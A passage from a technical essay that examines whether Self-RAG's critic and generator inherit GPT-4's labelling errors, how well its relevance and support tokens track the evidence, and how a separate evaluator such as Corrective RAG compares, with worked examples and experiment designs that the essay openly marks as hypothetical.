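Nobody has published a direct comparison of the critic with people, but the two agreement rates limit the possible results. If the sample rates hold across 1,000 support cases, GPT-4 differs from people on 100 and the critic differs from GPT-4 on 65.

If those 65 cases are all ones that GPT-4 got right, the critic differs from people on 165 cases and agrees with them 83.5 percent of the time. If all 65 are among GPT-4's 100 errors, and the critic gives the label that people would give, only 35 errors remain and agreement is 96.5 percent. In general, if GPT-4 differs from people at rate *a* and the critic differs from GPT-4 at rate *b*, then

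*|a − b| ≤ critic's rate of disagreement with people ≤ a + b*

| Judgement | Lowest possible agreement between critic and people | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 88.8% | 98.8% |
| Relevance | 75.2% | 85.2% |
| Support | 83.5% | 96.5% |
| Usefulness | 53.5% | 93.5% |

The true figure depends on whether the critic departs from GPT-4 where GPT-4 is wrong. If it departs mainly by not repeating GPT-4's random errors, its agreement with people will be near the top of the range. If the critic, a much smaller model, misjudges passages that GPT-4 judged correctly, agreement will be near the bottom. If its departures are unrelated to GPT-4's errors, agreement on support will be about 84 or 85 percent.

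Even these limits are too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty in the samples of 20. If GPT-4's true agreement with people on support could be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent, the critic's could be anywhere from about 62 to 100 percent. The generator then learns from the critic, and Asai and colleagues report no agreement rate for that step.

### Random errors and consistent errors

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic labelling errors. Random errors vary unpredictably from item to item and can come from random sampling of the kind Asai and colleagues used with GPT-4. Systematic errors push labels in a consistent direction, as when a model regularly gives higher scores than people would.

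The generator can learn to avoid the critic's random errors. Suppose a certain kind of passage only partly supports its sentence, and the critic marks a random 20 percent of these cases "fully supported" and the rest "partially supported". Like the critic, the generator minimizes its training loss by matching the proportions in its labels, here 0.8 for "partially supported" and 0.2 for "fully supported". It then writes the more probable label, which is correct in every such case.

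The random errors still affect the probabilities. In this example, Self-RAG's scoring formula gives a support score of 0.6, while a generator trained on correct labels would get 0.5. That difference could be enough to put a sentence above a threshold.

Suppose the critic always makes its mistakes on the same recognisable cases, such as sentences that paraphrase a passage but add a detail. The generator can learn to recognise those cases too, and it will mark them "fully supported" with high confidence. More training data of the same kind would reinforce the error.

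Self-RAG's printed training records contain possible examples of the critic's errors. In one record, a sentence from an answer about planning an event lists tasks such as creating a guest list, booking a venue and monitoring the budget. The accompanying passage defines delegation in management and mentions none of them. The critic marked the sentence "partially supported", though "no support" seems closer to the instructions. Of the five support labels in the printed records, this one and the "fully supported" label on the loose paraphrase about computer memory look too generous, and none looks too strict. Five selected examples can't establish an error rate, but they are consistent with the lenient example that GPT-4 received.

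*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites evidence that language models also tend to favour options listed early when labelling data, prefer longer and more detailed options, and struggle more as the number of categories grows. GPT-4's instructions for judging support list "fully supported" first, so a preference for early options could also have made its labels more generous. Asai and colleagues don't report trying a different order.

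These errors can be hard to spot in an overall error rate. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compares Llama 3 70B's labels for SemEval, a text-classification dataset, with labels that contain artificial errors. The overall error rates were similar, but Llama 3 70B's accuracy varied more across categories. A student model can learn the pattern when errors cluster in this way.

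### What other models learn from faulty labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give the clearest test of this distinction in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which studies what happens when a stronger student model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels. In one experiment, they represented science questions as lists of numbers taken from a language model and trained simple classifiers on those numbers. The supervisor used only some of the numbers and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce every judgement the supervisor made, including the wrong ones.

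| Labels the student learned from | Result |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's labels, with its own consistent errors | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| Correct labels with random flips, at the same error rate | Student much more accurate than its labels |
| The supervisor's labels with random flips added | Student about as accurate as the supervisor was before the flips |

The case with both consistent and random errors is the most like Self-RAG, because GPT-4 has consistent tendencies and random sampling adds noise to its labels. In the experiment, the student reproduced the supervisor's tendencies but not most of the noise.

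Burns and colleagues also kept the number of wrong labels fixed while changing which examples were mislabelled. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, an easy pattern to learn, students quickly learned to reproduce them. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the main experiments, the students' rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which is possible only if the students copied some errors. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 cases and the student agrees with it on 80, at least 10 of those agreements must be on cases the supervisor got wrong.

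The students also corrected some of their supervisors' errors, and larger students copied fewer of those errors. Burns and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student would have reached with correct labels was closed by the student. The largest students often closed more than half of it on standard language tasks. Some of those tasks involve deciding whether one text follows from another, which is much like judging support. Students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, a task closer to judging usefulness.

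Self-RAG's generator has less scope to correct its critic's errors. The largest students in these experiments were pretrained with far more compute than their supervisors. Self-RAG's smaller generator starts from the same model as its critic, so it has the same initial knowledge and little basis for correcting the critic's judgements. The larger generator has less than twice as many parameters as the critic.

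Theoretical work supports this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on a student's accuracy and calibration that depend on its supervisor's accuracy and calibration. According to the paper, training too long can also fit the student to the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues observed this on language tasks, where stopping at the best point would have closed 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But they needed correct labels to find that point. Overfitting mainly affected students that were much stronger than their supervisors, so Self-RAG's three passes through the data weren't necessarily too many.

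#### Students don't copy perfectly

A student can also fail to copy its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on the outputs of other classifiers. On handwritten digits, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on over 99 percent of test images. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, the teacher was a group of five networks, and the best student agreed with it on only 86 percent. Students had trouble matching their teachers even on the training images, apparently because training failed to find the right parameters. Stanton and colleagues also found low agreement on film reviews.

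Self-RAG's generator may therefore fail to copy some of the critic's errors. But imperfect copying can also lose correct judgements, so it doesn't necessarily make the generator more accurate.

As a control, Stanton and colleagues compared each teacher with a student trained by a different, independent teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did. Two accurate models will agree on most cases however they were trained, so high agreement between the critic and the generator would be weak evidence that the generator had learned the critic's errors. A better test would measure agreement only on the cases the critic got wrong.

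We also can't judge from a student's performance how closely it copied its teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that students never match their teachers completely, but that closer matches are associated with larger gains when training data is scarce. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which tests language models, finds only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship between teacher–student agreement and the student's performance. Self-RAG's generator could therefore have copied the critic closely or loosely and still produced good answers.

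#### Errors in the same places

The nearest thing to a direct measurement comes from named entity recognition, the task of finding and classifying the names of people, places and organisations in text. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) compares the errors of a large language model with those of XLM-RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on its labels:

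| Student's error | Share made where the labelling model was also wrong |
|---|---|
| Marked only part of a name, or too much text | 81.1% |
| Missed a name | 78.9% |
| Marked something that isn't a name | 63.4% |
| Gave a name the wrong type | 55.1% |

The student often made the same errors as its teacher, especially about where a name starts and ends. These boundaries are partly a matter of convention, like the line between partial and full support, so a student may learn its teacher's way of drawing them particularly easily.

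These percentages don't prove that the student learned all the shared errors from the labels, because an unusual name might confuse both models independently. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train another copy of the student on correct labels and count how many of the same errors it made.

Rare categories are a particular concern. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that small text classifiers trained on language-model labels lost accuracy and gave unstable predictions, with worse results on complex tasks and rare categories. Filtering the labels and combining several models only partly helped. In Self-RAG's training data, "no support" may be rare because of how the passages were chosen.

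### How passage selection adds false support labels

Self-RAG favors training passages that the critic marked relevant and at least partly supporting, so a single false approval can determine which passage the generator trains on.

Suppose the retriever finds ten passages, none of which supports the sentence, and the critic has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving each one. If these errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is

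*1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40*

In 40 percent of such cases, the record the generator learns from will contain a passage falsely labelled as supportive, even though the critic wrongly approves only 5 percent of unsupportive passages. In the other 60 percent, the rule picks one of the rejected passages at random.

Some of the remaining records have no support token, because the critic marked their passage irrelevant. If half of the rejected passages are irrelevant, 100 of these records would look like this:

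| Label in the training record | Number of records |
|---|---|
| Partially or fully supported (false) | 40 |
| No support (correct) | 30 |
| Irrelevant, with no support token | 30 |

Among the records with a support token, false labels outnumber correct ones, and averaging can't fix this. A generator that couldn't tell these cases apart would learn to approve most of them, even though the critic's original errors were random.

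The 5 percent rate is invented, and the critic's errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A vague sentence may seem to fit all ten passages, so the critic approves all of them or none. In that extreme case, the share of false records falls back to 5 percent. The share also depends on the number of passages. Asai and colleagues retrieved up to ten for each input, but with five passages and independent errors, the share would be 23 percent.

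The effect on the whole collection depends on how often the search fails to find any support. These figures use the same assumptions for 1,000 sentences, and also assume that the critic recognises a supporting passage whenever there is one and that this passage goes into the record:

| Sentences with no supporting passage | Records with a false support label | Share of all "supported" records that are false |
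|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 4% |
| 300 | 120 | 15% |
| 500 | 201 | 29% |

Searches probably fail less often for trivia questions than for open-ended instructions, which make up most of the collection. For example, an encyclopedia is unlikely to contain a passage that supports a list of tasks for an imaginary event.

The same rule makes the critic less likely to miss real support. If two passages support a sentence and the critic independently misses each with a probability of 5 percent, it misses both only 0.25 percent of the time. Selection therefore biases the training labels towards approval. Always recording the retriever's top passage would prevent the critic's errors from affecting the choice, but it would pair more of the training sentences with passages that don't support them.

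### Training cases differ from real use

Both sets of agreement rates come from reference answers, so neither shows how well GPT-4 or the critic would judge the trained generator's sentences.

A generator that had learned to judge support mainly by similar wording might approve a sentence it had copied from a passage but given the wrong year. Reference answers seldom contain such mistakes, so training would rarely have penalised this shortcut. We don't know whether Self-RAG relies on it, though it correctly marked its sentence about Rory Tapner as unsupported.

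The passages retrieved in training also differ from those retrieved in use, because the training searches included the reference answer. Near misses, such as the passage about *Lying* that the retriever returned for the question about *The Lie*, are therefore probably less common in training.

This would make an approval less trustworthy even if the generator's ability to judge stayed the same. Suppose the generator approves 95 percent of supported sentences and 20 percent of unsupported ones:

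| Sentences that are really supported | Approved sentences that are really supported |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 60% | 88% |
| 30% | 67% |

If supported sentences are common in training and less common in use, the generator's probabilities will probably be too high as well.

Self-RAG's ability to judge may also decline on harder cases. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on the puzzles overall, but on the hard ones they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. But large models trained on easy language tasks often did well on harder ones, so we can't predict from these results how Self-RAG would handle near misses.

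### How to measure inheritance directly

The evidence for the main claims varies in strength:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 usually agrees with Self-RAG's authors | Measured on 20 cases of each kind |
| The critic usually agrees with GPT-4 | Measured, but only on reference answers |
| Models learn consistent errors more readily than random ones | Measured in other models |
| Passage selection can add false support labels | Calculated from Self-RAG's rule, with an assumed error rate |
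| Self-RAG's generator repeats many of the critic's errors | Inferred |
| Its judgements are less reliable in use than on training cases | Inferred |

Researchers could test the last two claims with public materials. Asai and colleagues released GPT-4's labels, the code for training the critic and the generator's annotated training data. Their notes suggest that the smaller generator would fit on one or two A100 processors, though training could be slow. An experiment could proceed as follows:

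1. Collect about 1,000 sentences with requests and passages that weren't in the training data. Take half the sentences from reference answers and half from the generator, and search for the passages without using the answers.
2. Ask several people to judge support without showing them any model's labels.
3. Run the critic and the generator on the same cases, and count how many of the critic's errors the generator repeats.
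4. Train another generator on the same text and passages, but with labels from an independent source. Count how many of the original critic's errors it makes.

Suppose the critic makes 100 errors. If the original generator repeats 70 of them and the comparison generator makes 45 of the same ones, inheritance accounts for about 25. The other 45 cases would probably have been difficult for both generators anyway. The researchers should report results separately for reference answers and generated sentences, since the critic may make different errors on each. They might also need more than 1,000 cases, because the earlier limits imply only 35 to 165 critic errors on support per 1,000 reference sentences.

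Planting errors would be a cleaner test, because the researchers would know which labels were wrong. In one copy of the training data, they could change "partially supported" to "fully supported" for a random tenth of the sentences with that label. In another copy, they could change the same number of labels, but only on the longest of those sentences. They would then train a generator on each copy and compare its labels for new sentences with those of a generator trained on the unaltered data. If the generators behave like the models in Burns and colleagues' experiments, the random changes should have little effect on which label the generator chooses, while the changes to long sentences should make it label long sentences "fully supported" too often.

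## Do the relevance and support tokens track the evidence?

In a small check by Asai and colleagues, human annotators mostly agreed with Self-RAG's relevance and support tokens, but this doesn't show how the generator chooses them. It might mark a sentence "fully supported" because the passage contains the claim, because the claim was in its training data, or because the sentence sounds right. All three usually lead to the same token, since many retrieved facts are both true and familiar. They lead to different tokens when a passage is wrong, out of date or about someone else, which is when a reader most needs the token to be right.

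Researchers therefore need to measure whether the token agrees with a careful reader, and also whether it changes when the passage changes.

### What the annotators checked

Asai and colleagues took 50 samples from Self-RAG's PopQA answers and biographies. Annotators judged whether each output was plausible (a reasonable reply in a conversation) and supported (verifiable from the evidence). They also compared the relevance and support tokens with their own judgements and found them "mostly aligned". PopQA answers were rated both plausible and supported more often than biographies were.

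A sample of 50 leaves a lot of uncertainty. If annotators had agreed with 45 of 50 tokens, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 78 to 97 percent. The annotators also seem to have seen each token before deciding whether it was right, which could have biased them towards agreement.

The plausible-and-supported rating leaves out every output that Self-RAG had marked "irrelevant" or "no support". It therefore estimates how often the outputs Self-RAG approved are good, rather than how often all its outputs are good. Suppose Self-RAG rejects 10 of 50 outputs, and annotators find 36 of the other 40 plausible and supported. The rating is 90 percent, but if all 10 rejections were correct, only 72 percent of the 50 outputs are plausible and supported. The rating also doesn't count good sentences that Self-RAG wrongly rejected. Asai and colleagues don't make clear whether they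 left out the same outputs when they checked the tokens.

### The wrong book

Self-RAG's answer about *The Lie* has two wrong tokens, both because the generator treated a passage about Sam Harris's essay *Lying* as if it were about *The Lie*. The passage would support a very similar sentence, that Harris wrote *Lying*, but it contains no evidence that the two titles refer to the same book.

The relevance token was the natural place to catch that the passage was about the wrong book. The generator reads its own earlier tokens, so when it produced the support token, its input already included the mistaken judgement "relevant". The support token is therefore not an independent second check.

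The generator probably used the passage here, since Harris's name appears in it. A generator can use a passage and still misjudge what the passage supports.

### Sentences without a support token

In Self-RAG's biography of Sergei Bodrov, a Russian film director, only the opening sentence has a support token. The generator wrote the other two under "continue", the value of the Retrieve token for reusing a passage. The Ronaldinho biography has exactly the same sequence of tokens:

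| Sentence | Tokens before it | Support token after it | Does the passage back up the Bodrov sentence? | Does the passage back up the Ronaldinho sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieve: yes, relevant | Fully supported | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Retrieve: continue | None | No (his birth in Moscow) | Yes |
| 3 | Retrieve: continue | None | No (his presidency of the Russian Guild of Film Producers) | Yes |

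A reader who sees only the tokens can't tell which biography to trust. Both end with a usefulness rating of 5.

The annotators rated the Bodrov biography as only partially supported but counted its tokens as correct, because the passage was relevant and the opening sentence was fully supported. Both judgements are reasonable, but they show that an output's tokens can all be counted as correct even when two of its three sentences lack evidence.

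The unsupported sentences may distort the passage. The passage describes Bodrov as president of the jury at the Moscow International Film Festival, and the generator made him the president of a guild and a native of Moscow. A support judgement on each sentence might have caught this.

The generator can still produce a support token after "continue". In a biography of the singer G. Venugopal, it marked a sentence written under "continue" as partially supported. That judgement is sound, because the sentence credits him with over 300 songs in Malayalam, Tamil and Hindi films, while the passage refers to more than 300 films and mentions only Malayalam.

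An operator could have the software read the support probabilities after every sentence, even where the generator wouldn't write a support token. This requires no new search because the passage is still in the input. But in the printed training records, a support token follows only sentences with a newly retrieved passage, so the probabilities may be less reliable after other sentences. If the software doesn't make this check, the interface should show sentences without a support token as unchecked.

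### How to build a calibration table

When we count correct tokens, a correct token counts the same whether the generator gave it a probability of 51 percent or 99 percent. A calibration table compares these probabilities with people's judgements.

Self-RAG's support score isn't suitable for this without adjustment, because it gives half credit for partial support and so isn't the probability of any single outcome. A better quantity is

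*p(fully) / (p(fully) + p(partially) + p(no support))*

Researchers could build the table as follows:

1. Run the system on new questions, and record this probability for each sentence.
2. Ask people to judge whether the passage fully supports each sentence, without showing them the tokens.
3. Group the sentences by probability.
4. In each group, compare the average probability with the share that people judged fully supported.

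With invented results for 1,000 sentences, it might look like this:

| Probability of "fully supported" | Sentences | Average probability | Share judged fully supported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Above 0.9 | 600 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

An operator who accepted only sentences above 0.9 would expect about 18 unsupported sentences among the 600, but would get 108.

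The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, define as

*ECE = E[ |E[Y | p] − p| ]*

Here p is the stated probability, Y is 1 if the judgement turns out to be right and 0 otherwise, and E stands for an average. In a table like this one, it is the average gap, weighted by the number of sentences in each group:

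*(100 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.15 + 600 × 0.15) / 1,000 = 0.135*

A token can have a low calibration error and still fail to separate supported sentences from unsupported ones. About 70 percent of the sentences in this example are fully supported, so a generator that gave every sentence a probability of 0.70 would have almost no calibration error. Researchers should also report how often a supported sentence gets a higher probability than an unsupported one.

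Asai and colleagues' 50 samples would be too few for such a table. Each of the four groups would have about 12 samples, and chance alone could move a group's share by 20 percentage points.

#### Which sentences to include

The table should describe the sentences the system keeps, because those are the ones readers see. Self-RAG writes one draft for each retrieved passage. The more unsupported drafts there are, the more likely the generator is to approve one by mistake, and a ranking that rewards support will tend to pick that draft. The critic's choice of training passages can favour false approvals in a similar way. A second table covering all the drafts would show whether the problem lies in the judgements or in how the software selects among drafts.

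#### Using another model as the judge

Hand-labelling 1,000 sentences is expensive, so researchers may use another model to check support. Its errors then affect the table. On a similar task, a leading commercial model was right only about 75 percent of the time, as *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reported. Suppose a checker is right 75 percent of the time on both supported and unsupported sentences, and that 97 percent of the sentences in the top group really are supported. The checker would approve

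*0.97 × 0.75 + 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.735*

A perfectly calibrated generator would then look badly overconfident. An overconfident generator can also look well calibrated if it and the checker make the same mistakes, such as confusing two books with similar titles. People need to label a sample to find out how the checker errs.

#### Correcting the probabilities

Once researchers have labelled data, they can adjust the probabilities without retraining the generator. Yeh and colleagues use Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, w and b:

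*corrected p = σ(w × logit(p) + b)*

The logit of p is log(p / (1 − p)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. With w = 0.43 and b = 0.02, a probability of 0.97 becomes 0.82 and 0.80 becomes 0.65, which matches the invented table. But 0.30 becomes 0.41, which is further from the measured 0.25, so adjusting w and b can't correct every kind of error.

Yeh and colleagues studied confidence that an answer is correct, not confidence that a passage supports it. Platt scaling consistently outperformed the three other corrections they tried. Their full method, which also rewrites an answer's hedging words, reduced calibration error by up to 58 percent on questions like those used to fit it. A correction for support probabilities would need its own labels, and the operator should recheck it after changing the retriever, the subject matter or the generator's training.

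Platt scaling also can't fix the Harris answer, because as long as w is positive, a sentence with a higher support probability still ranks above one with a lower probability.

### Changing the passage but not the sentence

Even a well-calibrated generator might not base its judgements on the passage. On familiar subjects, passages mostly repeat what the generator learned in training, so it could judge support largely from memory and usually be right.

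The support tokens may not track the evidence in one output that Asai and colleagues present as an example of good citation. Asked when Sunday became the seventh day of the week, the 13-billion-parameter generator quoted at length from a decree by the Roman emperor Constantine. The printed passage contains the phrase "the venerable Day of the Sun" but not the rest of the quotation, which the generator probably remembered. The generator marked this sentence as fully supported. It did the same for its next sentence, which said that Constantine's adoption of Sunday as a day of rest made it the seventh day of the week. That claim echoes the question, and nothing in the printed passage supports it. Asai and colleagues shortened at least one of the two passages, so some of the missing evidence may have been in the full text.

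A controlled test would hold the sentence fixed and change the passage. The released 7-billion-parameter model makes this possible:

1. Choose a passage that contains a particular fact, and write a sentence stating it.
2. Give the generator the request, the passage, a relevance token and the sentence, in the same format as its training records.
3. Read the probabilities of the three support values without letting the generator write anything.
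4. Change one thing in the passage and read the probabilities again.

Holding the sentence fixed matters because, if the generator rewrote it each time the passage changed, a different support token could be due to the new sentence rather than the new passage.

The *Walking Dead* question gives a simple example. The fixed sentence is "Season 7 premiered on October 23, 2016."

| Change to the passage | Correct judgement | What a wrong judgement would suggest |
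|---|---|---|
| Reword it without changing the facts | Fully supported | The generator relies on matching wording |
| Delete every reference to the premiere | No support | It relies on memory or a shared topic |
| Change the date to October 30 | No support | It relies on memory or a shared topic |
| Replace it with a passage about a similarly named series that premiered on October 23, 2016 | No support | It matches the date without checking the subject |
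| Delete the premiere, then add "October 23, 2016" on its own at the end | No support | It matches the date without checking the claim |

The researcher must delete every statement of the fact. If the passage gives the date twice and the researcher deletes only one mention, "fully supported" is still correct.

These tests also avoid much of the labelling problem, because the researcher knows what each edit did to the evidence. People would still need to check that the edits worked as intended.

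The relevance token comes before the sentence and can influence the support token, so researchers could run each test twice, once with the relevance token fixed at "relevant" and once with the generator's own choice. They can also test relevance directly by checking that the generator marks the passage about the similarly named series "irrelevant" and still marks the passage with the wrong date "relevant". If changing only the date makes the generator mark a passage "irrelevant", the generator may be rejecting the passage for conflicting with its memory.

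#### Separating memory from reading

Changing the date in the sentence as well gives four combinations:

| | Sentence: October 23 (true) | Sentence: October 30 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| **Passage: October 23** | Supported | Not supported |
| **Passage: October 30** | Not supported | Supported |

A generator that uses the passage should mark only the top-left and bottom-right combinations as supported. If it relies on memory, it will mark both combinations whose sentence gives the true date. If it only checks whether the passage and sentence share a topic, it will mark all four. Simply matching dates would also produce the correct pattern, so the test needs the similarly named series.

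The correct token for the false sentence in the bottom-right cell is "fully supported", because the token depends only on whether the passage supports the sentence. A generator that withheld the token because the date is wrong would be using outside knowledge.

Memory may also influence the judgement without determining it. To measure this, researchers could compare facts that the generator can recall without a passage with facts that it can't. These average probabilities of "fully supported" are invented:

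| Passage | Facts the generator can't recall | Facts it can recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Supporting statement deleted | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Fall | 0.84 | 0.47 |

The generator responds to the passage in both columns, but the smaller fall for familiar facts suggests that it partly relies on memory when the evidence is missing. A similar comparison could test the effect of fluency by using a smooth sentence and a clumsy one that make the same claim.

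Asai and colleagues don't report tests of this kind. Self-RAG's handling of Rory Tapner is encouraging, because the generator rejected its own fluent sentence when the passage contradicted it. But that is one case, and nobody varied the passage to find out what caused the rejection.

### When a citation isn't the source of the answer

A support token can be correct even if the generator never used the passage to write the sentence. Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then retrieves and cites a document containing that fact. The document supports the sentence, but the model might have written the same sentence without it.

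Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation correct but unfaithful. They count a citation as faithful only if it points to a retrieved document that supports the statement and also helped cause the model to write it. They use "post-rationalization" for answering from memory and then looking for a document that agrees.

Someone who only wants to verify the capital of Germany may not care about the difference. It matters more to an operator who updates the documents and expects the answers to change. Wallat and colleagues also argue that it matters in law and medicine, where documents can be hard to interpret and readers may struggle to check the citations.

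They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer, Cohere, trained to give answers with citations. It has no Self-RAG reflection tokens, but the prompt makes it predict which documents are relevant and which to cite before it writes an answer. The experiment used questions from Natural Questions and had four steps:

1. The model answered a question using five retrieved documents and cited them.
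2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document.
3. The model answered again with the altered document in its input.
4. If the new answer repeated the phrase, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered document for it.

| Document that received the phrase | Question–answer pairs | How often the model cited it for the phrase |
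|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The percentages cover only answers that repeated the original phrase, which happened in 63 to 70 percent of cases. For random documents, that left 936 cases, with 116 citations of the altered document.

A bare phrase isn't evidence for a claim, so these citations suggest that the model often matches words. The difference between 12 and 57 percent suggests that a shared topic makes this more likely, although the random documents were also added to the end of the document list. In the case of *The Lie*, a passage about the right topic that contained the right words also misled Self-RAG.

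Wallat and colleagues' 57 percent figure is how often the model cited a document that they had altered to attract a citation. It isn't the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful, though the abstract implies that it is. The original source could still be in the input, so the model may have used that source and cited the altered document as well. They acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model produces its answer, but they didn't verify this.

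Self-RAG has less opportunity for this mistake because it writes each draft with one passage in its input, so it doesn't have to select which of five documents to cite afterwards. But it can still write a sentence from memory and cite that passage. Detecting this would require changing the passage and having the generator write the sentence again. If it still writes "October 23" when the passage has "October 30", the sentence isn't based on the passage, whatever the support token is.

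### Removing, replacing and duplicating passages

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, ran tests in which the model could write a new answer. They gave Qwen3 8B and GPT-5.2 five retrieved passages for each question from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The models returned an answer, a list of the passages they had used, and a confidence rating. Jain and Vedam then removed one passage, replaced it with a related but unhelpful one, or added a second copy of it.

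Removing or replacing a passage substantially reduced the accuracy of the models' answers and made their lists of passages match the known supporting documents less well. A separate test without retrieval confirmed that the original passages had been helping. The models' answers therefore depended on their evidence in this setting.

The lists are harder to interpret because Jain and Vedam compare them with the documents labelled as support in the dataset. A model gets credit for naming the right document even if it didn't use that document, so the measure is closer to a test of whether citations are correct than of whether they are faithful.

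They also combine several changes into a single score:

*divergence = 0.5 × change in listed passages + 0.3 × whether the answer changed + 0.2 × change in confidence*

The change in listed passages is 1 minus the number of passages on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. With Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA, removal and replacement gave average scores of about 0.61 to 0.63. Part of these scores follows from the design. If a model listed only passage 1 and the researchers removed it, the new list can't include it, and a switch to passage 2 would give a score of 0.5 even if the answer and confidence stayed the same.

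Adding a second copy tests the effect of repetition alone, because it provides no new evidence. It had much less effect on accuracy, but it changed how well the models' stated confidence matched their correctness, so repetition alone can affect how a model assesses its own answer.

The same test could expose a weakness in how Self-RAG adds up the scores of drafts that give the same answer. In the earlier example, three "true" drafts beat two higher-scoring "false" ones by 4.2 to 3.8. If the retriever returns another copy of one passage behind a "false" draft, "false" wins by 5.7 to 4.2, even though the copy adds no evidence. Removing duplicate passages before the generator reads them would prevent this.

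### Looking for memory inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs that a model detects a conflict between a passage and what it learned in training. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) does this with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states. The probe learns from pairs of statements to distinguish the one that agrees with the model's memory from the one that conflicts with it.

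Such conflicts affect ordinary models' answers. One of the paper's tests uses passages with deliberately altered facts and counts an answer as correct if it follows the passage. On the single-step questions, these models had the following exact-match scores:

| Model | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.4% | 64.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0% | 44.0% |

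The passages clearly influenced the answers, but all three models often failed to reproduce the altered fact. Exact match also penalises different wording, so not every failure means that the model answered from memory. Scores also depend on the prompt, since a specialised one raised Llama's to 67.4 percent.

The paper describes the internal states for agreeing and conflicting statements as linearly separable, meaning a flat boundary can divide them. Its two-dimensional plots show distinct clusters, but the plotting method can distort distances, so a trained probe is better evidence. The paper reports that its probes, trained on a different dataset, also worked well on data from retrieval systems.

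The probe doesn't measure whether a passage supports a sentence, and it may not isolate conflict with the model's memory either. Its training pairs contrast facts before and after researchers edited them, so the statements that conflict with memory also tend to be false. The probe could learn to detect false or unfamiliar statements instead. To rule this out, researchers could include true statements that contradict errors in the model's memory.

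A probe for Self-RAG would need to be trained on Self-RAG's internal states. Researchers could then take sentences that their passages support equally well and compare those that agree with the generator's memory to those that conflict with it. If the sentences that agree with memory consistently get higher support probabilities, the generator isn't judging support from the passage alone.

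## Is a separate retrieval evaluator better than built-in tokens?

A separate evaluator is easier to replace than tokens built into the generator, and adding one has made Self-RAG more accurate on questions about obscure subjects. But the best-known design, Corrective RAG (CRAG), judges passages only before the generator writes. It can replace the relevance token, but replacing the support token as well requires another evaluator that reads the finished answer.

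### How Corrective RAG works

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built their evaluator from T5-large, a language model with 0.77 billion parameters, about a ninth of the size of Self-RAG's critic. It reads the question with one passage at a time and gives the pair a relevance score from −1 to 1. The system then compares the scores with two thresholds:

| Action | When the system chooses it | What the generator receives |
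|---|---|---|
| Correct | At least one passage scores above the upper threshold | Filtered passages |
| Incorrect | Every passage scores below the lower threshold | Filtered text from the web |
| Ambiguous | Any other case | Both |

To filter the passages, the system splits them into strips of a few sentences, and the evaluator scores each strip. The system drops strips that score below −0.5, keeps up to five of the rest, and joins them in order. For a web search, ChatGPT turns the question into keywords, Google finds pages, and the evaluator selects paragraphs from them in the same way. The system prioritizes Wikipedia pages.

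Yan and colleagues set different thresholds for different datasets. On PopQA, the thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99, so a best passage score of 0.70 counts as "correct". For biographies, the upper threshold was 0.95, so the same score counts as "ambiguous". The lower PopQA threshold is almost at the bottom of the scale, so a single passage scoring −0.98 is enough to stop the system from discarding all of them. They added the middle action, "ambiguous", because performance dropped too much in early versions with only two actions when the evaluator was wrong.

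CRAG's evaluator does not check the answer. In the Rory Tapner example, Self-RAG's passage was about the right man, so the evaluator would probably have accepted it, and no later step would have caught the false sentence.

### What the evaluator learned to recognise

Yan and colleagues trained their evaluator on PopQA questions outside the test set. PopQA records the title of the Wikipedia page about each question's subject, and they used these titles to find relevant passages. They took irrelevant passages at random from the other search results, including some that look relevant but aren't, which are probably scarce in Self-RAG's training data. The labels don't come from GPT-4, so the evaluator can't inherit GPT-4's leniency.

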